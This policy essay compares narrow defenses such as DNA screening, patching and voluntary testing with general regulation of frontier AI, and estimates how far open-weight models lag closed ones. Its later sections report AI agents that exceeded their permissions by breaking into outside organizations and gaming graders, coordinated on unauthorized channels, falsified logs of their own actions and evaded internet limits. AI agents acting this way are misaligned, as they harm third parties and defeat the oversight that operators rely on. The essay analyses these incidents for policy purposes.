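| White House accord | Cyber, biological and chemical threats, alignment and unintended hacking | No | The company's board oversees the fix |

The top two rows are close to what optimists have said they can accept. Ball and Frazier wanted CAISI to test new models voluntarily, and Narayanan and Kapoor tolerate early testing because it can give defenders time to prepare. Testing is attractive because it produces information without giving officials a veto. If the NSA finds that a model is very good at attacking water-system software, it can warn the utilities and let the developer release the model anyway. Government testers may also know about attack methods that a company doesn't, so even a careful developer can learn from the tests.

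Critics say the flaw in the voluntary arrangements is that the government cannot veto a release. A developer can receive an alarming test result and release the model the next day. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, told Axios that regulation is like sport, in that the referee has to be separate from the players. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes combining independent evaluation with a power to block releases, which the company accepts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes replacing trust in institutions with verifiable evidence.

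The short list of threats also leaves out deception and disregard for operators' limits. A model can do well on every cyber, biological and chemical test and still behave in these ways, and the June order's benchmark does not test for them. Testers could add such behavior to their lists, and the October guidance on incidents suggests that the American center is interested in it. But each addition makes testing less focused on particular attack pathways and more like a general examination of the model.

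Helen Toner criticizes the timing as well. She expects any test required before release to be rushed, because developers are in a hurry to launch. A model can also do harm before release if employees misuse it or someone steals it. She told Axios she would rather have a technically capable agency examine the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every three months, whether or not a launch is near.

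Her proposal would catch problems that a release test misses, but it would make testing look much less narrow. An agency that inspects a company's best models every quarter is supervising the developer, even if it asks only about hacking and weapons. Optimists can accept testing as a narrow measure as long as it only informs people. If Congress makes the tests compulsory and lets officials block a release because of the results, it will have created a general rule for frontier models, even if officials can use it on only a few grounds.

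## Whether defenses can be ready before capabilities spread

Toner's adaptation buffer helps only if defenders finish their work before it runs out. Whether they can is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let B be the time needed to build a defense, including the time it takes people to install it or comply with it. Let D be the delay between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability. Let W be the warning, meaning how long before that first appearance the defenders start work. The defense is ready in time if

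W + D ≥ B.

If defenders start late, W is negative. For example, if a utility begins replacing its control systems three months after a frontier model becomes able to break into them, W is −3. With a delay of four months, the utility then has one month left.

### How long the delay is

Most estimates of D measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, because nobody can withdraw a model once its weights are public. Epoch AI, a research organization, put the average lag at four months for the period from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It compared models on an index of general capability that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, its researchers found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, so a statistical tie counted as catching up. When they required the open model's score to be higher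 outright, the lag grew to six months.

Epoch thinks its method may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though it describes its data as imperfect. If that estimate is right, the four-month gap would be nearly eight months.

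A general index is also weak evidence of whether a model can hack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking ability directly in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

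The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, some suitable for a data analyst and others for a security expert with more than ten years' experience. On these, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models that were four months older. The upper figure comes from simulated networks, including the 32-step attack that Mythos had completed in the spring. On these networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI trusts this result less because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan. AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so a determined attacker might find the gap smaller.

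AISI warned that its result did not show how soon open-weight models would match the jump in ability that Mythos Preview made in April. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model, like Mythos, can build complete, working attacks on software by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. On this account, defenders had four or five months before an open-weight model gained that capability.

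Anthropic has a commercial interest in describing a free rival as dangerous, and other tests suggest a longer lag. In *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, an October 2026 analysis for Epoch, Barry finds that GLM-5.3 scored at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That would be early 2026, before Mythos appeared. British and American government testers jointly examined Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and found that it trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

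A November test by the evaluation company Vals found a smaller difference. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian summary of a WIRED story, reports that an OpenAI model available only to approved users met about 81 percent of the objectives in two simulated break-ins, and an open DeepSeek model met 73 percent. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to get from one company's network into another's. OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives, and DeepSeek's met 21.

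Four to seven months is therefore a reasonable range for cyber skills in 2026. But none of these cyber tests measured whether a model could help someone grow a virus, so any calculation about DNA has to use a number from elsewhere.

The true delay could also be shorter. If someone finds a reliable way around a closed model's safeguards, its abilities are widely available on the day of release. Computing costs probably don't lengthen the delay much, because attackers can rent the hardware to run the largest open models, which don't run on a laptop. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 for the older closed models. By Vals's count, an attempt with DeepSeek's model cost two or three dollars.

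### DNA screening and software patches

President Trump ordered a new DNA screening policy in May 2025. The White House issued it in November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027, about 29 months after the order. If a capability spreads four months after the first frontier model gains it, a defense that takes this long must be started about 25 months before that model gains the capability to be ready in time.

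Since the work started in May 2025, the policy will be ready in time only if no frontier model gives novices serious help with a dangerous virus before June 2027. If open-weight models take seven months to match frontier models, that date becomes March 2027. Nobody knows whether a model can already give such help. OpenAI thought in early 2025 that its models were close to being able to, and the trial by Hong and colleagues that summer found no clear effect, but models have improved a lot since then. If a frontier model released in December 2026 gave serious help, an open-weight model could offer the same help by April 2027, half a year before the policy takes full effect.

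The figure of 29 months understates how long the government takes in one respect, because it covers only buyers with federal research money. NTI hopes Congress will pass a law early in 2027 that covers all buyers, and would give the Commerce Department a year to write the rules. Even on that schedule, the rules might not exist until early 2028, two years after senators introduced their bill.

In another respect, the figure overstates how hard the task is. If the White House had met its 90-day deadline and left the same 11 months for the policy to take full effect, the process would have taken 14 months. A policy written in 90 days might have been worse, but much of the delay was unrelated to the difficulty of screening DNA.

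Software patches have a very different timescale. A company that writes its own code and updates its customers' computers automatically may fix a flaw in days, while a hospital may take months to install the same fix. The table compares a patch that takes three months from discovery to installation with the two versions of the DNA policy. A negative number means defenders can start that long after the capability first appears.

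| Defense | Time to build | Warning needed if the delay is 4 months | Warning needed if the delay is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch (illustrative) | 3 months | −1 month | −4 months |
| DNA policy, if the White House had met its deadline | 14 months | 10 months | 7 months |
| DNA policy, on its actual schedule | 29 months | 25 months | 22 months |

Defenders who get a new model before the public can therefore wait for it to find a flaw and still have time to patch it. However, unless Anthropic's ledger misses a great many fixes, most of the flaws that the company had reported to open-source maintainers by late May were still unpatched when GLM-5.3 came out in August.

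Publishing a security fix can also leave defenders with much less time. Mozilla publishes the code for a Firefox fix before the update reaches users, and anyone can study that code to work out what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, Epoch, 2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could use such fixes to build attacks before the updates arrived. The model produced working attacks on six recent Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. Loading a web page was enough to let an attacker read files on the user's computer and steal saved passwords. Limits on the next frontier model would not prevent this, because anyone can already download GLM-5.3. Mozilla would have to ship its updates sooner after publishing the code, or publish the code later.

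In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026), a supporter of open models, calls the wave of serious software flaws disclosed in October 2026 the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialize. He expects the number of flaws to keep rising for a long time before it levels off. But he takes reports that emergency security teams are strained as a sign that the system is working, since more people and money are going into repairs. Teams would also be strained if the system were failing, so a better indication would be how often attackers exploit flaws before they are repaired.

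AI may also shorten the time needed to build software defenses, because models can write and test patches. It will probably speed up the production of vaccines and protective equipment less. oliviahelens, who works on biosecurity policy at the Institute for Progress, endorses the institute's argument that biological attackers are limited more by information and practical know-how, while defenders are limited more by factories and infrastructure. If so, better AI shortens the attacker's preparation more than the defender's, and a country needs to have its factories in place before it gets a warning.

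### What a short delay means for both sides

A delay of four to seven months weakens the case for restricting models. If an open-weight equivalent will appear that soon, keeping a model from the public deprives every honest user of it for a fairly small gain in time. Narayanan and Kapoor draw this conclusion in arguing that resilience should come first.

This is just as much a problem for people who want to wait for evidence of danger. Suppose a government does nothing about DNA until tests show that a frontier model can help a novice make a virus. W is then zero. If the capability takes four months to become widely available and the policy takes 29 months to finish, the public goes without the finished defense for 25 months after the capability spreads. Ball, who prefers to act early only on well-defined problems, would avoid this in biology because he considers biosecurity well defined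 enough to justify early action. His approach doesn't help with a danger that nobody has identified, because defenders can't start work on it before it appears.

A few extra months of delay can help even a slow defense. Suppose, for illustration, that a frontier model will first give novices serious help with a virus at some point in 2027 or 2028, with every month equally likely. With a four-month delay, the DNA policy is ready in time if this happens in June 2027 or later, which covers 19 of the 24 months. With a seven-month delay, it covers 22. The three extra months cut the chance that the policy is late from 21 percent to 8 percent.

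Starting three months earlier would have had the same effect without restricting anyone's access to a model. The White House's missed deadline delayed the work by 15 months, more than twice the longest delay in AISI's range. In this case, finishing the paperwork on time would have helped more than any restriction on models that doubled the delay.

Delay most helps defenders who can use it immediately. A paper, described in a post reproduced by Mediafax, compared the 13 large companies that first received Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese technology companies, which could not get it. The 13 disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than expected, or roughly 36 more per company each month. Anthropic chose those companies, so they may already have been unusually good at security. The gain shrinks to about 40 percent when the comparison group is 26 large companies outside China. Even the smaller figure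 suggests that early access helped, but the paper counts disclosed flaws, and defenders such as rural hospitals are safer only after they install the fixes.

Whether American restrictions can lengthen the delay depends on how open-weight developers catch up. One method is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's answers. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 does much worse on cyber tasks than the leading American models. If American companies refuse to answer advanced hacking questions or keep their most capable models private, competitors have less to copy. This would support release limits, but it is only a possible explanation for one model's results. The restrictions would not slow developers that can make the same advances on their own.

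Current American policy does little about open models, which set the deadline for defenses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary testing framework does not cover open-source models so far. Covering them would be difficult, because a Chinese company has little reason to volunteer. Open models also have defensive uses. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. But a critic of open releases points out in the same article that hospitals can't change their tactics within a week, as ransomware gangs can.

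### Whether the government can build defenses in time

How long most of these defenses take to build depends less on technology than on how fast public bodies act. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this is the weak point of their approach. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, their example of federal progress is a letter from members of Congress urging better coordination on cyber risks, and they note that it is only a letter.

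Funding for biodefense has been unstable. The administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut BARDA, the agency that pays for the development of vaccines and drugs against biological threats, by $361 million, or about 36 percent. It would also have roughly halved the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave BARDA slightly more than before, but the health secretary separately withdrew $500 million from BARDA's work on mRNA vaccines. A vaccine factory takes years to build, and a company may hesitate to build one if its main customer could lose a third of its funding in the next budget.

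The amounts are small by federal standards. oliviahelens helped write recommendations under which the CDC would spend $80 million a year on genetic sequencing of samples from travelers, wastewater and clinics to spot new pathogens early. The proposed cut to BARDA was more than four times that amount. The recommendations also call for steady funding for the national stockpile and for factories that could switch quickly to making vaccines. These measures would also help against natural outbreaks, so money spent early would not be wasted if AI turned out to be less dangerous than expected.

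Governments have usually waited until after an attack to spend large sums on defenses. US federal biodefense spending rose from about $700 million in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists. Much of the money went toward anthrax. A congressional investigation in 2021 found that for a decade, nearly half of the national stockpile's budget had gone to an anthrax vaccine. Spending after an attack comes too late to prevent it and may not prepare the country for a different one.

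The new DNA policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding," as NTI notes, and Congress has not guaranteed that funding. A future administration can also revise the policy because it is not a law. The policy will have been in full force for only about 15 months when the next president takes office in January 2029.

NIST also houses CAISI, so one agency is responsible for both DNA standards and much of the government's model testing, and funding for both is doubtful. Federal cyber defense is no quicker. Congress ordered a rule on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and companies probably won't have to follow it until early 2027. A defense that takes more than four years to build would need almost that much warning before a capability first appears, whichever estimate of the delay before it spreads is right.

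Some of the work can go ahead without the federal government. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), argues that companies, infrastructure operators, cities and states can build resilience, as they did in civil defense and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. It adds that companies have a self-interested reason to do so, because one that suffers fewer costly AI incidents may overtake a rival that adopted AI sooner. That is plausible for a bank but less so for a small water utility, which has no rival to overtake and little money to spend. Some defenses are also difficult for a state acting alone, such as screening DNA orders shipped from elsewhere.

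### What the supporters of narrow measures have secured

People who prefer narrow measures to general rules have had unusually favorable conditions since 2025, with a sympathetic administration, an Action Plan that Ball largely drafted, and support from both parties for DNA screening. They have obtained a DNA policy that binds federal grantees, a voluntary process for testing cyber skills, and several programs for sharing information about software flaws. By late November 2026 they still had no DNA law that covers private buyers and no long-term renewal of the information-sharing law, and CAISI's budget was still tiny.

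The argument for adopting these measures instead of regulating models is weaker while the measures remain unfinished. Someone who opposes a rule on frontier developers because DNA screening is better should be able to say when every supplier will screen and what will protect the public until then. The delay does not show that the measures are bad. Congress fails to pass many popular bills, and some supporters have pushed hard for these measures.

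General rules would face many of the same obstacles. The bills on frontier models were also stuck in Congress. If Congress passed a law in 2027 and gave an agency a year to write the details, developers would release several new models before it took effect. Any serious federal testing requirement would also need technical staff that CAISI lacks. Even oliviahelens, who favors "absolutely minimal regulation", wants more capacity at CAISI so that officials can understand what companies are doing and respond if necessary.

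General rules do have the advantage that only a few large companies must comply, and some rules can take effect quickly. California's legislature passed SB 53 in 2025, a year after the governor vetoed its stricter predecessor. A duty to publish a safety plan can take effect soon after a law passes because companies don't need new equipment to comply.

The government can act even faster when a single company controls the model. The Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable. No official could have GLM-5.3 withdrawn, because its weights are already on other people's computers. Governments can therefore control a frontier model most quickly and completely before anyone publishes its weights. The defenses that work afterwards are mostly the ones that take longest to build.

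## When the AI system itself is the attacker

Supporters of DNA screening and cyber defense mostly have human attackers in mind. But in 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of several real organizations without anyone telling them to, mostly while their developers were training or testing them. Good security makes a hospital harder to break into, whether the attacker is a criminal or an AI agent. People disagree about whether good security and ordinary engineering are enough, or whether somebody also has to govern how developers build and run their models.

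### Engineering instead of alignment

In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They think capable systems become dangerous only if they also gain power, meaning the ability to change the world. People who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can keep a capable enough system from gaining power, so they focus on giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a system's aims can be perfected, but they are optimistic about limiting its power.

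The essay's methods come mostly from ordinary engineering. A company can give an AI system only the permissions its task requires, monitor it while it works, and add fail-safes that return it to a safe state when it malfunctions. None of these measures requires solving alignment. The essay places the main defense against misalignment downstream of the model, in the same hardened infrastructure that keeps out criminals.

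Narayanan and Kapoor expected companies to adopt such controls largely out of self-interest and wanted safety regulation to fill any gaps. Two of their other expectations mattered more in 2026. They thought the risks came mainly from deploying AI, not from developing it, and they predicted that agents trained to maximize a single score over a long task would be more ineffective than dangerous in the open-ended real world. This kind of training is notorious for producing unintended behavior. In a boat-racing game, one program trained this way learned to circle forever and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the race.

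### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were the attackers in an incident involving Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI was testing the model on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some may have no solution. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access and meant each one to work alone.

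Two researchers from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate on a message board that nobody had authorized. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many were stuck on impossible tasks and looking for a way to fool the software that graded them. METR thinks they attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for answers online. Either way, the effort gained them nothing. Most already had the answer they needed to pass, but they expected the grader to check how they had obtained it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

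Starting on July 11, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some noted in their written reasoning that the company was outside their assignment and that they probably had no permission, but continued. When one agent paused because of this, another posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. In late May, a team there noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know how significant this was. Their repairs happened to erase the message board, but the agents built another within days after testing resumed.

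Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's alarm went off only on July 19, after agents had spent six days attacking OpenAI's network again. That day, the agents gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible for the Hugging Face attack when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

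OpenAI set the dates that METR's investigation could cover and could remove non-public information. There was also so much material that the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but OpenAI's own account matches METR's on the main events.

Better security at Hugging Face would have made the attack harder. The agents used login credentials exposed on the internet, which a routine search might have found, and unreported flaws, which a program like Glasswing might have caught. Hugging Face did use AI to help defend itself, but Mowshowitz stresses in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* that the attack succeeded anyway. Hugging Face also couldn't stop the agents at their source, because they were running on OpenAI's computers. *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces,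 $100M Compute* (Ticong, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later asked OpenAI for records of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing power for cyber defense. Providing that computing power would be one way to make a developer pay for defenses that its models make necessary.

A review before public release would not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI did not plan to release the main model and the attack took place during the kind of test that such a review relies on. A law that required testing would lead to more tests like this one, so it would also have to require developers to run them safely.

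Duties on the developer would have addressed the failure most directly. OpenAI's technical report states that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. Mowshowitz quotes Harry Booth as saying that models under evaluation ran on a separate system that OpenAI did not monitor by default. A rule could require a developer to monitor its internal tests as closely as its products and to investigate signs like those of late May, neither of which anyone outside OpenAI could have done.

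### Anthropic's tests and the later discoveries

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during cyber tests, the earliest in April. The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal Anthropic model, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

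MINT Research's *Agents and AI Security* (2026) explains how the test setup contributed to the breaches. Claude's instructions incorrectly stated that it had no internet access, and they gave a fictional target the same name as a real website. Anthropic at first described the breaches as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. Tim Hua challenged that description on LessWrong the same day. A month later, Anthropic accepted much of the criticism. It still blamed its own security, but it also identified two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

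The UK AI Security Institute also had an incident with Mythos 5 during cyber testing, and Anthropic was still investigating it at the end of August. Government testers therefore need secure test environments as much as developers do.

These cases all involved tests of hacking, but another incident involved OpenAI agents that were only supposed to retrieve information from the web. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 472* that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German message board that the agents had been using to communicate with one another. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* also describes an attack on RubyGems, a code repository used across the software industry. The researchers who uncovered it say that agents uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal credentials. OpenAI confirmed that its agents were involved but called their actions benign. By mid-September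 the company had disclosed six more cases and announced a system for reporting them, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

The table gives a rough judgment of what could have prevented or limited each incident.

| Incident | Who brought it to light | Security at the target | Duties on the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Would have slowed the agents | Monitor tests and follow up early signs |
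| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic | Might have blocked entry, though the targets had no reason to expect an attack | Check that a test is cut off from the internet |
| German message board | Outside researchers | Limits on automated posting might have helped | Restrict and record what agents do online |
| RubyGems | Outside researchers | Checks on new packages might have caught some | Restrict and record what agents do online |

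Outsiders found the last two incidents before OpenAI acknowledged them, which is a bad sign for any plan that relies on developers to report their own problems. This is also a reason to fund the people who run public websites and code repositories, since they may be the first to see an agent that its developer has lost track of.

### Carelessness or misalignment

Several skeptics blamed the companies for the incidents. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous* (2026), the newsletter writer SE Gyges argues that people can always turn AI systems off, because the systems need electricity, hardware and constant human maintenance. Gyges says that nobody was paying attention in July, and that the solution is to make companies watch their systems, as airlines, pharmacists, banks and power plants do. Gyges adds that most AI companies now do this without a law requiring it, and that there has been no big incident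 since.

The point about switching systems off is true but incomplete. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but for eight days after they entered Hugging Face's systems, it didn't know there was anything to stop. The comparison with airlines and banks also supports more regulation than Gyges' tone suggests. Governments license and inspect both, and an airline cannot decide for itself how closely to watch its planes.

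Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, likewise says that OpenAI had not properly restricted its agents, and he criticizes people who accepted the industry's story about how powerful the agents were. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applies this objection to the law. A Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general are investigating the attack, and the paper warns that investigators who study the model's behavior instead of management's decisions may end up making OpenAI's defense for it.

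Their warning is a good one, but a company can be negligent about containing a system that also has a dangerous tendency. Azhar (2026), in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok*, compares the agents to the worm that a student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. It infected about 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time, because it copied itself more effectively than Morris had intended. The worm had no mind, and Morris was clearly responsible for it, but it still spread because of its design.

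Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* argues that the attack should be called misalignment, even though the agents were following OpenAI's instruction to solve a problem and presumably nobody had thought to forbid breaking into another company. It argues that misalignment was always going to look like this, with a system carrying out an instruction in a way that the people who gave it would never have accepted.

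OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents became more likely to probe systems outside their task and to communicate without permission, and that the training rewarded some of the probing. CyberScoop reports that the company considered the attack as much a failure of alignment as of security. Better containment would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but it would not have changed the behavior they had learned in training.

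Both explanations can be true of July, but they lead to different predictions. If carelessness was the main problem, serious incidents should become rare now that companies are watching. If training keeps producing agents that ignore limits, the incidents will continue and become harder to detect as the agents improve. METR found a small sign of the second outcome. In about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. They did it only on a small scale and to fool the grader, but monitoring relies on the same kind of record.

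Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, described the attack in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, as a major warning shot and possibly the last one. The Nation quotes her as saying it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with earlier hacks. That distance can't be measured, and the agents had no plan to take over anything. She is more persuasive in her practical worry that future agents may hide their tracks better and companies may hide their problems. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

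Tests of GPT-6 Astra give some reason to expect attacks by the AI system itself. The UK AI Security Institute tested the model before release in a full simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people install. Nobody had asked for an attack, and the targets were outside the model's task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

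At these rates, a company that ran the same task ten times would have a 97 percent chance of at least one such attack with Astra and a 48 percent chance with Sol (1 − 0.708¹⁰ ≈ 0.97 and 1 − 0.937¹⁰ ≈ 0.48). METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, so even behavior that occurs in one run in a thousand would probably appear many times.

The simulation does not measure how often Astra would attack in ordinary use. Testers can design a scenario that makes an attack unusually attractive, and the filters might have blocked some of the runs. Completing an attack also takes skill, so Astra may have succeeded where Sol tried and failed, without being more likely to try. Its owner would need stronger controls in either case. The result also shows that testing before release can reveal this behavior if testers look for it. But the institute published the result on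 September 28, more than three weeks after OpenAI started giving customers access.

Defending targets limits what such an agent can do, and a patched server stays patched whoever attacks it. But the July agents had no particular target. They moved from company to company looking for anything useful, and the ones on the German site needed only a place to leave messages. It is hard to list and defend every such place in advance. The last target in July was OpenAI's own research network, which no government program for hospitals or utilities would have protected.

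### What the skeptics revised

Narayanan and Kapoor responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They admit that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit that they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as hacking, because its progress is so uneven.

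Narayanan and Kapoor still think the incidents were mainly a security problem. OpenAI had not used known methods that would have prevented the attack, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put additional money into controlling agents from outside before spending more on alignment. However, they disagree with security experts who think the problem only requires applying thirty-year-old techniques. Agents will keep improving, and Narayanan and Kapoor say companies will be able to control them only by investing enough in new methods. They say they are cautiously optimistic that this can work.

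Their policy recommendations have changed more than their theory. They want the law to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they want standards for how those companies govern themselves. Borrowing Amodei's phrase, they call such standards a key way to pace the frontier. These standards would apply to a developer before it had any customers and would not target a particular attack pathway. They had already accepted some safety regulation and transparency requirements in 2025, so this is not a reversal, but it goes well beyond hardening targets.

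Narayanan and Kapoor also see the summer's events as evidence for their view that AI progresses gradually enough for society to respond. The agents' behavior became public while they were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm, and the public reaction was fierce. This description is fair, but the discovery depended partly on luck, because OpenAI had overlooked the signs in May and outsiders had to find the German posts. Gradual progress gives people time to respond only if somebody notices the early incidents, which is a good argument for requiring companies to report them.

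In a later essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, they say that warnings that AI will soon end humanity are sincere but wrong, and that they harm AI safety. But they agree that governments spend far too little on preventing disasters. Before Covid, an international panel estimated that most countries could prepare adequately for pandemics for one or two dollars per person a year. Most of the recommendations that such panels have made since 2009 were never carried out. They think cybersecurity is in even worse shape, because hardly anyone in the field studies catastrophic failures. They consider it at least possible that swarms of agents could take over the internet, as Amodei has warned, and they want security experts to study this. But they object to treating biological and cyber risks as problems for alignment researchers to solve.

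Ball had anticipated part of the problem in June, when he stressed the decisions developers make before release. Other skeptics changed their views less. In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Cal Newport suggests the AI companies' uncertain finances should have been the summer's main story. That may be right for investors, but a company short of money also has a stronger incentive to skip safety work.

### Pauses and a shelved release

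The developers responded to the incidents mainly by changing how they trained and ran their models. After the July attack, OpenAI isolated the research model's weights and delayed its largest training runs. According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), it paused some training for its latest models for two weeks and kept its biggest planned run on hold until August 28. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had also temporarily paused some training.

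OpenAI had to stop again within a month. On September 20 an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training and testing in which its most capable models could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. At the end of September, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

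An optimist can reasonably point out that no law required any of this. The September incident did little known harm, yet OpenAI paused expensive work because of it. The company's own tests also found the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra before any customer could use it, as Narayanan and Kapoor expected would happen with an unreliable system.

But these were all decisions about models, and no DNA supplier or hospital could have made them. They also depended on OpenAI's judgment of its own work. In July the company resumed testing a few days after its agents caused an outage, because its leaders thought they had fixed the problem. In September it promised to resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but no outside body had to agree. Keeping GPT-6.1 Astra from the public also does not prevent OpenAI from running it on its own network, where the July attack began.
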